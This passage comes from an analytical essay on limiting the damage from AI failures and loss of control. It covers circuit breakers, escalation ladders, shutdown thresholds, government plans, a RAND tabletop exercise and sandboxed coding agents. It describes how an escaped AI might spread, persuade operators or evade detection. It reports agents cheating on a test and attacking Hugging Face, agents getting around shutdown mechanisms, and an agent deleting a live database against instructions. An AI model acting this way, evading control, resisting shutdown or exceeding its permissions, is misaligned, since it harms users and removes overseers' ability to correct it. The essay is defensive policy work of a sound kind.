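| Chance that all 100 fail at once in a given year | 1% | Almost zero |

With ten systems instead of one, the average hospital loses its records twice as often. But when one of the ten fails, the 90 unaffected hospitals can take urgent patients from the other ten, which is impossible when all 100 lose their records at once. If the total harm rises much faster than the number of hospitals affected, ten systems are better despite the extra failures. If the harm to each hospital is the same however many others are affected, the single system is better.

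The estimate of "almost zero" also assumes that the ten systems share nothing. If a tenth of their faults came from a component they all contained, all 100 hospitals would fail together about once every 500 years. That is a fifth as often as with one system, but much more often than the estimate suggests.

Variety also costs money. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, which kept the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, but the cheapest way to get three is to ask the same model three times, which gave the least protection in tests by Nogueira and colleagues. Real variety still requires different models, different suppliers and staff who understand them all.

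Extra parts also introduce new faults, as Amazon found when two copies of its address program interfered with each other. And redundancy can make secrets easier to steal. If Aldmoor stores its customer list with two companies, it loses the list only if both fail, but a thief needs to break into only one. For the weights of a dangerous AI model, where theft is the main worry, fewer copies may be safer.

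Left to themselves, the hospitals would probably end up with too little variety in their systems, much as firms buy too little spare capacity. Each manager would pick the popular system, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, because choosing a different one would mainly benefit other hospitals' patients.

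## Whether loss of control over AI can be kept recoverable

A hospital can switch to a spare patient-record system only if its staff can take the faulty one out of service. After a loss of control over AI, nobody can reliably take the AI out of service, so people would have to regain control before they could trust any system it can reach.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He treats these as different problems. People need a plan for regaining control when doing so is extremely costly, but no such plan can help when it is impossible. The useful work on impossible cases therefore has to come beforehand, and its aim is to turn them into extremely costly ones. In the simple model, that means lowering q, the chance that a failure is terminal.

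He also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, in which no system is trying to take over. For example, many agents might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, or compete for electricity or money until little is left. He counts gradual disempowerment as accidental too.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

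Some accidents happen too fast for officials to discuss a response. Suppose purchasing agents at several companies start outbidding one another, and their total losses double every minute from £1,000. If officials took 20 minutes to agree on a response, losses would reach about £1 billion. An automatic limit of £1 million on total losses would stop the agents after about ten minutes.

Gruetzemacher wants companies and governments to install such limits, which he calls circuit breakers, before anything goes wrong. A circuit breaker cuts the connections between systems when some measurement passes a set level, and people can reset it quickly. He expects this to work for accidents because nothing is resisting the intervention, so the problem should stop once the systems can no longer reinforce each other's behavior.

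He compares circuit breakers with trading halts and emergency reactor shutdowns. American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close, which happened four times in March 2020. A reactor's emergency shutdown, or SCRAM, stops the nuclear chain reaction when a safety measurement leaves its permitted range. In both cases, people know what to measure and have control over the system, and a false alarm does little harm compared with the danger. AI has no agreed equivalent of a 7% fall, and it is unclear who could halt every connected agent at once.

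An automatic shutdown may not be enough to prevent an accident, even for a reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. But their fuel kept producing heat, the tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

The breaker itself can also fail. Gruetzemacher would make disconnection the default, so that a damaged breaker cuts the AI off. This is sensible for an AI that recommends films. But if the AI helps run an intensive-care ward, an unnecessary disconnection could kill someone, so the hospital would need a way to run the ward without the AI before it installed the breaker.

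Circuit breakers also seem poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, although Gruetzemacher's scheme assigns them to accidental cases in general. If people lose control over many years, there may never be a sudden change to trip one.

Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which officials choose each step, get authority for it and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is over. A breaker that resets quickly would give an adversary another chance, and a fixed rule cannot adapt when the adversary does. He borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where each step is partly a signal to the other side, but he uses it mainly to keep the response in proportion to the danger and to reserve the most damaging steps for the most senior people.

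Both approaches have three classes of response.

| Class | Reach | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility, such as a data centre | Automatic off switches, and points where the AI must wait for a person | Closer monitoring, and isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a country, and dividing up its networks | Cutting networks, withholding computing power, and acting with other countries |
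| 2 | Widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, and cutting the links between them | Shutting down electricity and factories despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 2 response would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and would not normally let a machine trigger it. He might allow an exception if people can no longer give the order or carry it out.

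The main weakness of an escalation ladder is that working through its steps takes time. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some losses of control might unfold faster than people can make decisions. He also thinks that a system running in more than one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so there may be few useful steps between Class 0 and Class 1.

### Contain, neutralise, recover

The first step in every class is containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to keep operating. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Containment succeeds if the AI can no longer act freely, even if it still exists. This requires the authorities to know where the AI is running and to be able to control the infrastructure there, which may not be possible if the AI has spread widely.

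The second step, neutralisation, is to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. If officials skip it, they may restore the conditions in which the crisis began. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale when it wiped its agents' message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the board was soon back. The wipe had removed the messages but not whatever led the agents to write them.

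After an accident, neutralisation may only require turning off the mechanism that let the agents coordinate, then restarting each system in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check it. An adversarial AI would be much harder to remove because it would be trying to survive. Some researchers have suggested building a specialised AI to hunt it down. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer calls this speculative and warns that people might lose control of the specialised AI too.

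The surest method would be to leave some networks off indefinitely or to replace them and the computers attached to them. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had come close to ending humanity. They would be under great pressure to turn the networks back on, and might see no sign that the AI was still there. The one-attempt argument also applies here, because an adversary that survived would know how people had responded.

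Recovery, the third step, has to repair the damage from both the AI and the shutdown. Gruetzemacher thinks losing digital networks for a few days could break supply chains. The longer neutralisation takes, the more there is to repair.

### Making a shutdown possible and bearable

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of resilience. The first would close off routes to irreversible loss. For example, every large power system would have a physical shutdown that people control and software cannot bypass, and restarting the system would take two people on site. Robots would have a hardware check that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control.

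He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. If an operator disconnects a cable by hand, no software can reconnect it. But an AI might persuade the operator to reconnect it. Requiring a second person makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

The list of routes also has to be complete, because an adversary would look for any that the defenders had missed. Gruetzemacher would ask a large group of experts to draw up the list and keep it current, but he is unsure which organisation could manage the project. His examples assume that today's secure systems would withstand a superintelligence. Nobody can test that until one exists, and by then it might be too late to fix any weaknesses the test revealed.

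Some of these safeguards could create single points of failure. If every delivery robot and hospital robot needed permission from the same equipment, a fault there would stop them all. Several independent sources of permission would reduce this danger, but each would be another target for an adversary that wanted to keep its robots running.

The second kind of resilience would help society endure the shutdown itself. It includes reserves of food and medicine, backup power, and plans to keep a government working. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no country has acted on their findings.

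He also hopes that both kinds would deter an AI system from trying to take over, since it would be less sure of winning and have more reason to believe that people would order a shutdown. This deterrent effect is speculative because it depends on how such a system would weigh its chances.

Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. He is probably right about shutdown switches at power stations, which are also useful in other emergencies. It is less obvious that voters would pay for years of spare food and medicine to prepare for a shutdown that might never happen.

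### When a shutdown is worth ordering

Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for each class of response should roughly match the damage the response would do. If the threshold is measured by damage the AI has already done, officials would wait too long, since an AI that was gaining power might do little harm until it was too late to stop. It makes more sense to compare the damage a response would do with the loss it is expected to prevent.

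Let p be the probability that a catastrophe will follow if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown is sure to work, it is worth ordering when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm and prevents a loss of 100 units. It is worth ordering if the chance of that loss is above 1%. If preparation reduces the harm from the shutdown to 0.2 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

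Preparation matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and has a 0.5% chance of happening, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.5. An unprepared government would do better to wait, because a shutdown would cause a loss of 1, while a prepared government should act, because its loss would be only 0.2.

The threshold rises if the shutdown might fail. With a 50% chance of success, the unprepared government should act only above a threshold of 2%. The threshold also rises if neutralisation takes longer, because C grows with every week the networks stay off.

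False alarms are a serious problem even when the rule works as intended. Suppose a real loss of control begins in one year out of 1,000, and monitoring detects 90% of these events but also raises a false alarm in 2% of other years. Over 10,000 years there would be nine true alarms and about 200 false ones, so each alarm would have about a 4% chance of being real. That is above both thresholds, so every alarm would lead to a shutdown under the rule. For each real emergency detected, the country would go through about 22 unnecessary shutdowns, at a total cost of 22 units without preparation or 4.4 with it.

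Either cost is well below the loss of 100 that the one necessary shutdown prevents. But a government that had shut down the country's networks twice over false alarms might not dare to do it a third time. Preparation could make this worse by justifying shutdowns on weaker evidence. If the threshold for acting is a 1% chance that the alarm is real, alarms that only just reach it include 99 false ones for every real one. At a threshold of 0.2%, they include 499.

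The rule needs more care when the loss is terminal, because cutting power to billions of people might itself cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If the rule ignores that risk and counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the faintest suspicion seems to justify a shutdown. If a shutdown had a 0.5% chance of causing such a collapse, it would lower the total risk of terminal failure only if the AI posed a risk above 0.5%. Stocks of food and medicine would help by making the shutdown easier to survive.

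In a real crisis, officials would have to estimate p within hours, and nobody would know it with any precision. According to the House of Lords Library, experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI that actively evades control will become a significant risk.

### What other plans add

Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control, although officials would need to do both to estimate p. RAND's earlier *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers both more fully, but it found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, but models may behave differently when tested, and people can run and modify open models without anyone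 watching.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting loss of control, and that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. If they are right, some of the money for shutdown switches might be better spent on earlier detection.

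The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any sign of a loss of control in research, testing or everyday use. By that standard the world is already past Level 0, since the paper lists AI systems getting around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. Shared levels would help officials in different places describe the same danger in the same way, but those officials would still have to decide which level justified which response.

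Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on limits that people can set before anything goes wrong. They would restrict where an AI works, what resources it can use and what it is allowed to do with them. For example, an AI that schedules repairs for a power company may need to read sensor data but does not need to operate the switches. These limits are practical today because they don't require anyone to know what the AI wants or exactly how capable it is.

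But they expect competition to erode the limits as companies profit from giving AI more access. Every change to a system or its surroundings then alters the risk, and in a vulnerable society "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out but do not write one. Gruetzemacher's classes of response are an attempt to fill that gap.

Gruetzemacher also describes two 2026 papers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In one, Whittlestone and Hobbs name three conditions for a loss of control: the AI has goals that people did not intend, it resists correction, and it has enough power to act. If all three are necessary, removing any one would prevent a loss of control. Shutdown plans mostly address the AI's power to act. In the other paper, Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone examine gaps in how the British government handles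 the risk.

### Government plans

In February 2026, an MP asked the British government how it coordinates preparations for a loss of control over AI across departments. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but did not say how departments coordinate. Another minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the government's register of AI risks includes loss of control. That entry does not show that the government is prepared, though it may have plans that it does not publish.

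Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. California and New York have passed laws that require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. But according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, these laws apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A company could therefore have many small losses of control without having to tell anyone, and officials would miss the cases that could best help them improve their plans.

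Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have introduced a bipartisan bill that would let federal officials order a company to disable a model the officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to introduce it again. This power would be useful while the company still controlled the model, but much less useful against copies running elsewhere.

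China has also officially recognised the problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the 2025 update to a Chinese framework for AI safety added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. This principle could make it easier to discuss shared procedures with other countries, but it is not a plan for what to do in an emergency.

### Exercises and real incidents

The closest thing to a test of these ideas is a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

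The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first the players did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if it was an AI that had escaped control, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. They could not do both, so they spent much of the discussion on who had carried out the attack.

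This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's framework, which prescribes different responses to accidents and adversaries but gives no way to tell them apart during a crisis. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A practical plan could begin with those steps and leave the rest until officials knew more.

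In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They rated the government's ability to shut down particular systems as poor and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted a plan, but nobody had written one. They also asked for backups of essential services. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks they would need to coordinate a response.

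Each session lasted two hours, and the scenario specified in advance how far the AI would spread. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of whether any response would work, though it is good evidence of what officials would want to know. Smith and colleagues plan to run it again with prepared responses for the players to criticise. There is no public evidence that any government has switched off real infrastructure to rehearse for a loss of control.

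Vermeer also studied the tools available for a crisis like the one in the second half and concluded that they are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. Gruetzemacher replies that cutting off part of the internet may be enough to disrupt such an AI, though it would probably survive elsewhere. Neither view has been tested in practice. Together they suggest that the chance of recovery depends heavily on acting before the AI has spread.

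A small, real loss of control over AI occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test to attack Hugging Face. People regained control and the immediate damage was limited, but detection was slow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed between the first sign of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor the system on which it tested models.

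A circuit breaker might have helped if someone had connected it to the right system. The incident is weak evidence about whether people could regain control of a more capable AI, since these agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take power. It does show that a leading developer can take a week to notice a problem it caused. In September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee sent the British government a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether its rules for reporting such incidents were adequate.

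The evidence is more encouraging for limits that a company sets for itself. OpenAI had committed to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk in its safety policy. In August 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had done so after an unreleased model, Astra, reached that level for cybersecurity. The pause worked somewhat like a circuit breaker, because OpenAI had chosen the trigger in advance. But OpenAI controlled the model throughout, and a two-week delay is far less disruptive than shutting down a country's networks.

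No company or country could contain a widely spread AI alone. Gruetzemacher lists having no plan for international coordination among the biggest limitations of his framework, since a government that acted alone might have to interfere with computers in other countries. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, players wanted a private line to the Chinese government about escaped AI, set up before the crisis. Without one, a country could be ready to shut down all its own data centres while the same AI kept running abroad.

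## Whether limiting the damage leads to more failures

A country that expected to survive a loss of control over AI might take more chances with it, just as a firm with good backups might watch its agents less closely. The hazard rate is f × q, where f is the number of failures a year and q is the chance that a failure is terminal. Cutting q therefore lowers the hazard rate unless f grows by at least the same factor.

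The society that has one failure every five years, with one in twenty terminal, has a hazard rate of 1% a year. If better containment cuts q tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, but people become so confident that failures rise twentyfold, to four a year, the hazard rate doubles to 2% a year. The chance of surviving a century then falls from 37% to 14%.

There are two ways for f to grow, because it is itself a product:

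f = uses per year × chance of failure per use

If the staff at Aldmoor, the booking firm, stop checking their agent's work because they have a backup, each use becomes more likely to fail. If they check as carefully as before but give the agent twenty times as many tasks, the chance of failure per use stays the same. With q a tenth of what it was, Aldmoor would then get twenty times the work for twice the risk. That might be worthwhile for a firm, but it would be bad for humanity under permanent exposure, where survival depends on the total hazard rather than the hazard per task.

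Only growth in AI use that the safety measure causes should count against it. AI use is rising quickly, and if it would have risen just as fast without backups, then backups limit the damage without adding failures.

### Cable barriers on Swedish roads

In the late 1990s, Sweden chose to limit the severity of road crashes. Its policy, Vision Zero, accepts that drivers will make mistakes. *2 + 1-roads with cable barriers* (Bergh, Carlsson and Wennerström, 1999) describes the objective as no deaths or severe injuries in traffic.

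One of the worst problems was a type of two-lane road 13 metres wide. *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*, from the Swedish road research institute VTI, reports that Sweden had about 3,700 km of these roads in the 1990s, with almost 100 deaths and 400 severe injuries on them each year. From 1998 engineers rebuilt many of them as 2+1 roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other, swapping at intervals so that drivers in both directions can overtake. A cable barrier separates the two directions, so a driver who drifts across the middle hits the cable instead of an oncoming vehicle.

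The strongest evidence comes from narrower roads, nine or ten metres wide, that got the same treatment from 2009. Vadeby (2016), in *Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden*, compared crashes before and after the rebuilding and used a control group to adjust for the general trend in road safety and for changes in traffic. Crashes that injured someone fell by 21%, while deaths and serious injuries fell by 50%. Roads sometimes get barriers after a few unusually bad years, and crashes would then have fallen somewhat anyway, but correcting for this gave very similar results. The study covered only a short period after the rebuilding.

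The authorities also raised the speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h on almost all of these roads when the barrier went in. They deliberately traded some of the extra safety for higher speeds, and the roads still became much safer. Vadeby adjusted for traffic, so the study cannot show whether the faster, safer roads attracted more driving.

On the wider roads, crash frequency and severity changed separately. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by the road-safety charity iRAP, reproduces a 2009 comparison of rebuilt roads with the normal rates for roads of their kind. The table below leaves out junctions, and the change in injury crashes can be calculated from the other two columns.

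| Type of 2+1 road | Injury crashes per km driven | Deaths and serious injuries per injury crash | Deaths and serious injuries per km driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, 90 km/h | 24% lower | 66% lower | 74% lower |
| Barrier, 110 km/h | 20% higher | 55% lower | 46% lower |
| Barrier, expressway, 110 km/h | About the same | 58% lower | 56% lower |
| Painted line only, 90 km/h | 5% lower | 36% lower | 39% lower |

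On the ordinary 110 km/h roads, injury crashes were 20% more common than normal, but each did 55% less harm on average. Total harm was therefore 46% lower (1.20 × 0.45 = 0.54), so the barriers passed the test. This comparison is weaker than Vadeby's because the roads may have differed in other ways. In one early count, deaths alone fell by about 80%, but the count included only 11.

Whether crashes became more frequent also depends on which crashes one counts. *Swedish Vision Zero Experience* (Bergh, Carlsson and Larsson, 2002) reports that drivers hit the barriers very often, normally without injury. The total number of collisions may therefore have risen while injuries fell. A company that judged its AI safeguards only by the number of incidents could abandon one that was reducing harm.

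The Swedish results are encouraging for severity limits in general, but they only partly apply to AI. Engineers understand the forces in a crash and can test a barrier by driving cars into it. A hostile AI system might look for a way through its barriers, which drivers don't do. People can also drive for only so many hours, whereas a firm can go from one agent to a thousand in a week.

### Seat belts and riskier driving

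The best-known evidence on the other side comes from American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features. Most of these make crashes less deadly rather than prevent them.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to car safety rules by driving less carefully, which economists call offsetting behaviour. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". He later recalled in Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant had estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the claim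 as saying that the rules saved people inside cars, but extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most tests had found at least some offsetting, but these tests used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who drove worse.

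*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One drivers, is the closest match to the question about q. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and between 1963 and 1973 the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal, which corresponds to a lower q.

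Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to go faster when racing becomes safer, because speed wins races and their rivals will speed up if they don't. Most commuters gain only a few minutes by driving faster. AI companies compete hard for customers and for the lead in research, so they may behave more like racing drivers than commuters, but nobody has tested this.

If Peltzman is right, the extra risk may also fall on people the safeguard doesn't protect. A backup protects the firm that runs an agent, but if the firm then uses the agent more freely, its customers may face more leaks and wrong payments, which the backup doesn't prevent. The Swedish barriers did not shift harm onto outsiders in this way. iRAP reports that the rate of deaths and serious injuries among vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, fell by about 90% on the rebuilt ordinary roads, though part of the drop might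 be because fewer of them used those roads.

### Two targets for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators keep better containment from becoming an excuse for more accidents by setting one target for damage to the reactor's core and another for a large release of radioactive material.

Draft US guidelines discussed in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper (NRC, 1997) set a target of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. The usual US target for a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can get to safety, is one per 100,000 years. A plant that only just met both targets would have a q of 0.1, meaning its containment would fail in one out of ten core-damage accidents.

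With only the release target, an operator whose containment building failed in just one of every 1,000 accidents could let the core melt once a century and still meet the target, because 0.01 × 0.001 is one in 100,000 a year. The core-damage target rules this out. According to another NRC policy paper, separate minimum standards for prevention and mitigation are meant to keep a balance between the layers of defence.

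These targets are only as reliable as the calculations behind them, and the 1997 paper notes that NRC staff had not attached confidence levels to their estimates. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had five major core meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American target. But most of those reactors were outside the United States, and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns.

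The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl show how much a containment building can limit the damage. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the containment building, but its concrete walls held. Some radioactive gas escaped, and the two million people living nearby received an average dose well below that of a chest X-ray.

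Chernobyl's reactor had no such building around it. In April 1986 a power surge blew the reactor apart, and a fire burned for about ten days, spreading radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year.

Containment does not explain the whole difference. At Three Mile Island the chain reaction had stopped within seconds, and leftover heat melted the fuel over the following hours. At Chernobyl a design flaw made the chain reaction speed up as cooling water turned to steam, so power rose far beyond the normal maximum almost at once. An explosion that violent might have broken a containment building too. Fukushima's reactors had containments, but they leaked.

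Containment also allowed exposure to grow somewhat, because American regulators approved reactors closer to cities than they would have without it. It is harder to tell whether containment made operators less careful. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found complacency in the industry, but blamed it on years of operation without visible harm to the public, not on containment in particular.

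AI companies could set two similar targets, but they would struggle to calculate either one. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and how much pressure a wall can take. Molten fuel follows known physics and does not search for weak points in its containment. Regulators also license each reactor, so the number of reactors cannot jump simply because containment has improved.

### Sandboxes that let agents run unattended

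Developers of AI agents openly treat limited damage as a reason to give the agents more freedom. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Huang and Zhou explain that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox guarantees a limit on any damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says of its own coding agent, Claude Code, that with a tight perimeter "you can relax oversight". Docker, which sells sandboxes, advertises that users can give an agent directions and then "step away".

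Claude Code used to ask for permission constantly, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* first reported that requests fell by 84% in internal use after the company added a sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland at Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms now run in the sandbox.

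These numbers show that bounded agents act with fewer interruptions. None of these companies has published how many damaging actions its agents took before and after they were bounded, so any claim that sandboxes raise f is an inference.

Fewer human approvals may not mean much less care. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, so people would let through about 86 of 100 such commands. Dropping human approval would let through all 100, or 16% more, and a sandbox would need to cut q by only about 14% to make up for it. In the same test, Claude Code's auto mode, which automatically approves safer actions and blocks others, would have let through 11 of 100. Anthropic sells the product, and Willison wants more independent confirmation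 of its security claims.

More use could increase failures far more than less care would. If agents that nobody has to watch do five times as many tasks, f rises fivefold even if each task is as safe as before. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. It credits better safeguards and training with making failures less likely, but says the possible damage from a failure keeps growing as access expands. It adds that an agent that can only read a database can be deployed "far more broadly" than one that can change live data.

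The greatest danger may come from failures that the safety measure does not cover. Suppose a firm's agent could put it out of business either by deleting its database or by leaking its customer list. A new backup makes deletion harmless, so the firm uses the agent twenty times as much, which gives the agent more chances to leak the list.

| | Deletions that would close the firm, per year | Leaks that would close the firm, per year | Hazard rate |
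|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Backup, same use | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Backup, twenty times the use | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The backup worked as intended, but the firm ended up in twice as much danger. A more cautious firm could have given the agent more work only on tasks where it never sees the customer list.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (November 2026), Bhatia and Neuman describe how easy recovery might also make developers careless. A developer can require an agent to reach a certain level of confidence that the user wants an action before taking it. If the required confidence is high, the agent asks more questions, and the user gets tired of them. If mistakes are easy to undo, the developer may lower the required confidence and let the agent guess. The developer gets a smoother product, while someone else suffers the extra failures. Bhatia and Neuman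 call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that the effect "has not been measured".

They still want automatic recovery, but each time a system has to undo an agent's action, that agent's reputation score would fall permanently, even if the recovery was perfect. A firm could go further and set two targets, as nuclear regulators do. Aldmoor might decide that no single mistake may set it back by more than an afternoon's work and that four restorations a year is the limit. After the fourth, the agent would have to ask for permission again.

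### Whether survivable failures reduce later ones

Survivable failures can also lower f if people learn from them. Suppose each failure leads to a fix that cuts the chance of failure per use by 5%. After about 45 failures, that chance would fall to a tenth of its original value, enough to offset a tenfold increase in use. A firm might well get through 45 small failures, but humanity could hardly count on surviving 45 losses of control.

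There seems to be no published study of whether reports of AI incidents have reduced repeat failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* comes closest to the data such a study would need. In it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. They warn that the registry cannot show how often agents fail or whether safeguards work, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

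Companies do respond to failures, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion and Amazon did after its outages, but that doesn't prove that similar failures become less common. The registry includes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions. Nine months later, a different agent deleted PocketOS's database. Two cases are too few to establish the overall rate, but publicity about the first was not enough to prevent the second.

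To learn from a failure, people have to notice it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI that found people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also notes that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. Good recovery may make failures even harder to notice. If Aldmoor's software restored deleted data automatically within seconds, the staff might never learn that the agent kept deleting it.

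The people who could prevent a repeat also have to hear about the failure. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed in time, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to warn its other customers, yet the operators at Three Mile Island had received no warning when their valve stuck.

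AI incidents have the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* notes that outsiders cannot analyse reports that developers keep to themselves. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues explain that it defines these mainly by harm that has already happened, so a near miss like Davis-Besse's might not qualify. *When AI Fails, What's Next? (2026)* drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, so it does not capture repairs that organisations make in private. Companies may therefore be learning more than outsiders can measure.

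A lesson from one failure helps with other failures only if they share its cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, calls an event a "variant" if it has similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking (2025)*. Fewer variants for a given amount of AI use would be some evidence of learning, though less news coverage could also reduce the number reported.

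Incident records can at least show what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures without one, 87 of which did real harm. A developer who tested only against attackers would have no practice at catching such failures.

Finally, people need time to act on the lesson before the next failure. The American nuclear industry could use what it learned from Three Mile Island for decades because it kept running the same reactors. AI models change much faster, so a lesson about one model's behavior may soon be out of date. Lessons about passwords, permissions and backups should last longer, because a new model can make the same mistake if a firm gives it the same access.
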